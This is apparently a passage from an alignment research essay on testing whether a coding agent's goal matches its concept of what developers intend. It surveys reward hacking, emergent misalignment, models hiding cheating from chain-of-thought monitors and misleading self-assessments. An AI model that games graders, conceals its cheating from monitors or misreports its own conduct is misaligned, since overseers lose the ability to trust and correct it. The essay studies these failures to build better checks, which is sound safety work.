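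The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so the larger gap suggests that the models had learned to please graders in general, not just to edit tests. The comparison is inexact, however, because the documents set the grader against OpenAI's leadership, and there is no particular reason to expect Kimi K2.5 to treat those people as its developers.

### When the measurement points to the wrong party

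To test whether the gap identifies the right party, Højmark and colleagues built three model organisms from gpt-oss-120b, one meant to please users, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. For each one, they instructed the model to act for that party and kept the runs in which its final action suited the party. They then removed the instruction, had the model rewrite its reasoning as though pleasing that party were its own aim, and fine-tuned the model on the result.

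On short Python problems, the measurement identified the right party for all three organisms. For example, when the grader and users disagreed about comprehensions, the organism built to please the grader had a gap of 81 points in the grader's favour. But on the other three evaluations, the organism built to please users leaned slightly towards the grader.

Højmark and colleagues attribute this result to the organism rather than the method. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader, and this organism had learned its role least well of the three, though it had moved towards users compared with the original model. The explanation is plausible, but developers measuring an unfamiliar model would not have this background to help them interpret a surprising result.

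A gap near zero is especially hard to interpret. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training many times before they got reliable results. Even then, models that could recall an invented preference when asked about it sometimes failed to recall it during a task. So a new model with no gap might not care about the grader, or it might have failed to recall the grader's preference. Most of the tasks were short, and a model's memory of the documents may be less reliable in long ones.

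The measurement also depends on fine-tuning having changed only the beliefs the researchers meant to change. The documents may have changed the model in other ways, and Højmark and colleagues did not broadly compare the models on unrelated tasks before and after fine-tuning.

### Whose wishes move the model

The method shows whose wishes influence a model's behaviour without locating a goal inside it. But a large grader gap doesn't show whether the model values approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, which the check would have to establish.

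The gap can also hide a match. Suppose developers repeat the promise-breaking test on four models and get these invented results:

| Rate when grader wants completion, developers want honesty | Rate when grader wants honesty, developers want completion | Grader gap | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 80 points | The model follows the grader |
| 10% | 90% | −80 points | The model follows the developers |
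| 5% | 5% | 0 points | The model keeps promises whatever either party wants |
| 90% | 90% | 0 points | The model finishes tasks whatever either party wants |

The last two models have the same gap but behave very differently, so the developers need to check both rates as well as the difference. If the real developers want an honest model, the one that breaks only 5% of its promises may be what they intended. It resembles Hubinger and colleagues' internally aligned model, whose goal has the right content but doesn't depend on its information about what people want. The model that follows the developers would break promises as soon as it believed they wanted it to.

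Changing a model's beliefs tests whether its behaviour depends on its intent concept, whereas the check tests whether its goal agrees with that concept. Developers who could read both the goal and the concept could combine the two tests. They could use documents to teach one copy of the coding agent that they now cared more about memory use than speed, then read its goal and intent concept again. If the documents had worked, the concept would have changed. If the goal had changed too, it would depend on the concept, although the agent might still be using the concept to serve another aim. If the goal still favoured speed, any earlier match would have been between two separate representations, and the developers would have to compare them again whenever their wishes changed.

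## Errors that training puts into both goal and concept

Comparing an agent's goal with its concept of what developers intend can't reveal an error that both contain. Training could produce such an error in several ways, and each needs a different safeguard.

### Flawed labels

Developers can create a shared error by using the same labels twice. Suppose reviewers approve edits that corrupt a few unusual names, and the developers use these approvals both to reward the coding agent and to train a probe for its concept of what developers intend. The rewards push the agent's goal towards whatever reviewers approve, and the labels lead the probe to the agent's representation of what reviewers approve. The check then finds a match, although both the goal and the probed concept reflect reviewer approval rather than what the developers intend.

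*What Values May an AI Learn?*, a post by the blogger simonskade, gives one argument for expecting rewards to have this effect. It describes a hypothetical chatbot with three parts: an actor that proposes text, a model that predicts how the user will reply, and a critic that scores the proposed text. People reward the chatbot when its answers look honest, helpful and harmless, and the critic learns to predict that reward from what the model part is computing.

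The critic might learn to value honesty, meaning text that matches what the model part believes. The model part probably already computes how the text differs from its beliefs, because users react badly to statements they can tell are false. But it also predicts what the user believes, and probably computes how the text differs from that too. The critic could just as easily learn to penalise this second difference, and so follow the rule "say what the user believes is true".

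This rule is about as simple as honesty and predicts reward better. Whenever the chatbot gets away with a falsehood, the reward is higher than an honesty rule predicts, so training weakens the honesty rule. Training also weakens it when the chatbot tells the truth and the user wrongly marks it down. The post extends the argument to "do what the human wants", which it takes to mean what the human would like if they knew all the consequences. Whether the human will like a piece of text seems simpler to compute than that, and again predicts reward better.

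By itself, this argument gives reason to expect a wrong goal but not a wrong concept. The model part learns from users' replies rather than from rewards, so it represents both what is true and what the user believes. The check would therefore detect a mismatch between the goal and the concept, unless the developers had also used the flawed labels to choose the concept.

The argument is also weaker for language models. simonskade says that they don't have a separate model, actor and critic, and that they start from human writing, while the imagined critic starts from nothing. Kwon could read a sender's intent in models before any fine-tuning, so a language model doesn't have to learn the concept from rewards. simonskade's post grants that starting from human reasoning probably helps make current models mostly nice, but this may matter less as reinforcement learning continues.

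One of the post's remedies is to keep the AI ignorant of how people train it, ideally with no picture of the people who give the rewards. This would interfere with the check, because those people are often the developers, and an agent that knew nothing about them would have no concept of their intent to compare its goal with. The other remedy, to stop training the critic before it learns to value reward directly, would not have this drawback.

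### Features that both use

Even if the developers have found the right concept, training can change it and the goal together. Suppose the agent represents each edit x by a list of features φ(x), such as how fast the program is and whether its output is correct. The goal weights these features by a, and the concept weights them by b:

goal score = a · φ(x) and concept score = b · φ(x).

The check can detect a training change that affects only a, because the two scores then differ. A change to φ affects both scores, and when a = b they agree on every edit no matter how φ changes. For example, the feature for "correct" might gradually come to mean "correct on the test inputs". The agent would then pursue that kind of correctness and also think that its developers wanted it.

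Fine-tuning on a narrow subject can change a model's behaviour broadly. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave harmful answers on subjects unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, traced it partly to features that represent a "misaligned persona". *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranked attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another, by how much they contributed to a direction associated with misaligned answers. Three of the five highest-ranked locations were the same in every fine-tuned model.

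Separate fine-tuning runs can alter the same few parts of a network, and those parts affect many kinds of behaviour. These results don't establish whether the model's concept of what people want also changes.

### Rewards as evidence of what people want

A model could also reach a shared error by reasoning sensibly. Developers usually reward what they want, so a model that knows this can treat its training as evidence of their wishes. Suppose it starts out thinking there is a 90% chance that they want speed on all inputs and a 10% chance that they want it only on the tests. Suppose also that an edit that is fast only on the tests is twice as likely to be rewarded if they care only about the tests. Each such reward then halves the odds that they want speed on all inputs, which start at 9 to 1. After four rewards, the odds are 9 to 16, and the model is only 36% sure that they do.

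An agent that knew how often graders are faulty would learn much less from each reward. Models also don't normally receive a record of their rewards, so the agent would probably have to infer them from its own habits. Some models seem able to do this. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 models on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, then asked the models to describe themselves without showing them examples of their behaviour. Across 15 versions of the models, the rank correlation between how harmful a model was and how harmful it rated itself was 0.79. A coding agent with this ability could notice that it writes programs to pass the tests and conclude that somebody must have wanted it to.

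METR suggests repairing a scoring function when a monitor catches a model exploiting it, instead of punishing the model. This would stop later training from rewarding the wrong behaviour and from giving the model false evidence about what its developers want. But it works only for exploits that somebody catches, and METR's own search shows that they are easy to miss. METR looked for cheating by one model in two ways, by examining unusually high scores and by having a monitor model read the runs. Both methods found the same two cases, but only the monitor found another two, and only examining high scores revealed a fifth.

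### What o3's verdicts could mean

On some tasks, o3 reliably judged its own cheating to be in line with what the user wanted. The same error could be in both its goal and its concept, if o3 pursued the score and internally represented this as what the user wanted. The tasks could also have been ambiguous, or o3's answers may not have reflected what it represented internally.

Ambiguous instructions are not a good general explanation, because METR tried its tasks on people and AI agents to make sure the instructions were clear. Ambiguity may still explain some cases. The instructions for one task allowed only a small set of operations, and models often used others. METR left this task out of its count because it couldn't tell whether the models were breaking the rule to score higher or had forgotten it. Cybersecurity tasks are another likely source of confusion, since they involve hacking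 by design.

Three further tests would help to separate the explanations:

| Test | Shared error | Ambiguous task | False report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several people who didn't write the task judge the plan | They agree that it is cheating | They disagree | They agree that it is cheating |
| o3 judges the same plan in a new conversation, as another agent's work | Acceptable | Either verdict | Cheating |
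| A probe for the intent concept, tested on other tasks, reads o3's activations | Acceptable | No clear verdict | Cheating |

None of these is conclusive alone. A model might excuse another agent's cheating for the same reason it excuses its own, and the probe might have found the concept of approval. Developers should also ask for a verdict before the work starts. Järviniemi and colleagues found that as Mythos 5's attack went on, it became more likely to say that a real person was simulated, so an agent can acquire a convenient belief during a single task. An error acquired this way would be missing from the earlier verdict, while one that came from training should already be there.

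METR's questions were about o3's own actions, so the results don't distinguish between the three explanations. The evidence is also from 2025, and the best current models rarely cheat, so researchers have fewer cases to study.

### Whether misaligned models still recognise harm

Emergent misalignment is a better test of whether goal and concept change together. If a model starts giving harmful advice but still classifies such advice as harmful, its behaviour has changed but its concept hasn't. If it also starts to classify the advice as acceptable, its concept has changed too.

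In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct on six kinds of bad data. They asked each resulting model 350 questions, ten times each, and had another model judge the answers. They also showed each fine-tuned model descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI and asked which it resembled more.

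| Fine-tuned on | Questions with at least one harmful answer in ten | Chose the misaligned description |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial, medical or extreme sports advice (three models) | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Bad security advice | 97% | 0% |
| Bad legal advice | 92% | 0% |

The models in the last three rows were often harmful but described themselves as aligned. A second experiment suggests that this was not shared error, although it resembles it. Weckauff and colleagues showed each model one of its own answers beside an invented one, where one of the two was harmful and the other harmless, and asked which it would be more likely to give. The insecure-code model picked its own answer 97% of the time when that answer was harmless and 14% of the time when it was harmful. The model trained on risky financial advice picked its own harmful answers 99% of the time,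 but its own harmless ones no more often than chance.

Neither model recognised its own work reliably. The first mostly picked the harmless answer and the second mostly picked the harmful one, so both must still have been able to tell them apart. Fine-tuning had instead changed how the models behaved and, in some models, how they described themselves. In a preliminary analysis of activations, the directions for harmful behaviour and for self-assessment were nearly at right angles in every model, so behaviour and self-assessment can change separately.

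Ratings give some evidence that the concept moved a little. When the models scored other models' answers from 1 to 5, all six rated harmless answers too harshly and harmful ones too leniently. For the financial model, the typical error on the safest answers was about two points. A model might rate this way because its idea of harm had shifted, or because it was unsure and guessed near the middle. Weckauff and colleagues say they would need further controls to tell which explanation is right. A third possibility is that fine-tuning had damaged the models' abilities. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, warn that the usual tests can confuse lost capability with misalignment.

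After insecure-code training made a model misaligned, Wang and colleagues fully suppressed the misalignment with only 200 harmless examples. That is too few to teach a model right and wrong from scratch, so its original concepts had probably survived.

The evidence suggests that emergent misalignment changes a model's conduct much more than its concept of harm. That would help the check, which catches a wrong goal if the concept is still right. But harm is an easier concept than developer intent, since nearly everyone recognises harmful advice. A reviewer who sincerely approves a subtly broken program misleads the agent much more about what people want.

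Experiments that reward cheating on code are closer to the coding agent's situation. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reproduced earlier experiments of this kind with open models. The models consistently learned to cheat but became badly misaligned only on some tests, so learning to exploit a grader evidently doesn't always corrupt a model's wider values. Researchers could test how it affects the intent concept by asking such models, before and after training, which edits their developers would want from another agent.

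### Readings that change without the conduct improving

If developers train a model on the results of the check, it may learn to pass the check without acquiring the goal they intend.

Google saw a related effect in a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent during training, while features of the solutions that suggest cheating became 26% more frequent. The share of cheating cases in which the model didn't mention the cheating rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden, the model mentioned cheating about as often throughout.

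Anyone who judged this model by its written reasoning would have thought it was improving, when its conduct had become somewhat worse. The result shows that training can make a source of evidence about a model less reliable, though a probe of the model's activations might not fail in the same way.

A model's description of itself can also improve faster than its behavior. Vaugrante and colleagues fine-tuned their misaligned trivia models again, this time on correct answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' average rating of their own harmfulness fell from 0.62 to 0.14, close to the original models' level. Their measured harmfulness fell only from 0.71 to 0.43, still well above the original models' 0.07. Developers who relied on the self-ratings would have thought the retraining had almost fixed the models.

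### Taking the concept from another model

Developers could avoid some shared errors by taking the concept of developer intent from a model that didn't go through the same training. The closest candidate is an earlier checkpoint, a copy of the same model saved before the graders had much influence on it. If training on the tests has changed what the agent thinks its developers want, the earlier copy should still have the old concept.

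That concept will contain fewer errors from later training, but it will also be less complete. A checkpoint from the end of pretraining has no information about rules that the company wrote later, and it may not represent what a complicated edit does. The developers could have the later model or an engineer describe the edit's effects, then ask the checkpoint only whether people would want them. If the description came from the later model, the developers would again have to trust a report that they couldn't fully check.

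Comparing the two copies can also show where training has changed the concept. Suppose they give different verdicts on 12 of 200 edits, and the earlier copy changes its verdict on seven after the developers explain the technical facts to it. In those seven cases, the later copy had probably just learned more about programming. In the other five, training might have changed the model's concept of what people want, so the developers should judge those edits themselves.

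An early checkpoint isn't free of errors either. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that the text used in pretraining shapes how a model behaves later. The paper also reports fine-tuning four differently pretrained models on three harmful datasets, and all four became emergently misaligned on each dataset. Good pretraining did not prevent this, which is a reason to keep the early checkpoint.

A separately trained model can be as capable as the agent, so its concept need not be so poor. Its value as a check depends on how independent its errors are from the agent's. Suppose each model's concept is wrong with probability 0.20, and two wrong concepts always agree. If the errors are independent, the chance that both concepts are wrong when they agree is 0.06. If half of each model's errors instead come from a shared source, such as the same misleading text, that chance is 0.14, so checking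 against the second model removes less than a third of the original risk.

Models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, and their graders may make similar mistakes. Models from the same company can be more closely connected. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* points out that if Anthropic used the affected models' reasoning to start training later ones, the later models could partly inherit misleading habits of reasoning. (CoT, or chain of thought, is a model's written reasoning.) A company that wanted an independent standard would need to know which models had helped train which others.

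Developers also can't copy a direction from one network to another, because separately trained networks use different coordinates. They would have to compare the two models' answers to the same scenarios instead. Fine-tuned versions of a single base model are a partial exception. Weckauff and colleagues found that classifiers trained on one of their models' activations worked well on the others. A probe trained on an early checkpoint might therefore work on a later one, but long reinforcement learning could change the network more than their short fine-tuning did.

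### Cases that only the developers have judged

Developers need to make some judgements themselves, whichever model they use. They can label a set of edits and keep the set out of the agent's training and away from the graders and whoever looks for the intent concept. If the goal and the concept agree with each other but not with these labels, the developers have found a shared error.

Checking random edits would be an inefficient way to find an error that is in both the goal and the concept. If both are wrong on one edit in 200, a random set of 50 has only a 22% chance of including such an edit. The developers would find these errors more often by choosing edits where training probably taught the wrong lesson, such as those from tasks whose scoring function somebody later had to repair. However, they couldn't use the result to estimate how common the errors are in ordinary work.

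These cases are hard to label because the people labeling them have to understand the programs better than the original reviewers did. The cases also become less reliable as tests when they are reused. If developers see that the agent fails on a held-back case, change its training and test it again on the same case, they are gradually training on it, so they would need to keep writing new ones. Even careful labels will contain some of the developers' own mistakes.

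### A test with four model organisms

Researchers could measure how often the check misses a shared error by building model organisms in which they control the goal and the concept separately. The intended goal would be speed on all inputs, and the planted error would be speed on the test inputs only.

| Model organism | What it pursues | What it thinks developers want | Accurate result |
|---|---|---|---|
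| Neither shifted | Speed on all inputs | Speed on all inputs | Match |
| Goal shifted | Speed on the tests | Speed on all inputs | Mismatch |
| Concept shifted | Speed on all inputs | Speed on the tests | Mismatch |
| Both shifted | Speed on the tests | Speed on the tests | Match |

Researchers could shift the concept with invented documents, as Højmark and colleagues did with beliefs about graders, and shift the goal by rewarding the wrong edits. Changing one without the other is difficult. An agent whose goal depends on its intent concept would start writing programs for the tests as soon as it believed the documents. To create the organism with only a shifted concept, the researchers would therefore have to keep rewarding speed on all inputs, and those rewards might undo the documents' effect.

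Researchers would need to confirm that each organism had turned out as planned before the check, using methods other than those under test. They could infer the goal from the agent's choices between edits, and the concept from its judgements of what developers would want from another agent. The people running the check should not know which organism they were testing.

Suppose researchers built 20 organisms of each kind, with different planted errors. The ordinary check might report a match for 19 of the 20 organisms whose goal and concept both shifted, a miss rate of 95%. A high rate is expected because the goal and concept do match in these organisms, so it is more useful to measure how far each safeguard lowers the rate. If the researchers took the concept from an earlier checkpoint instead, the check might miss only six of the 20, or 30%. But it might also raise false alarms about four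 of the 20 unshifted organisms instead of one, because the earlier concept is poorer. With so few organisms, if the measured miss rate were 30%, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 54%.

Mixing unrelated data into the model organisms' training would help keep the planted errors from being unrealistically easy to find. Even then, developers couldn't infer from the miss rate how often ordinary training produces a shared error. To estimate that, they could compare early and late checkpoints from many real training runs and have people judge the cases where the concept changed.
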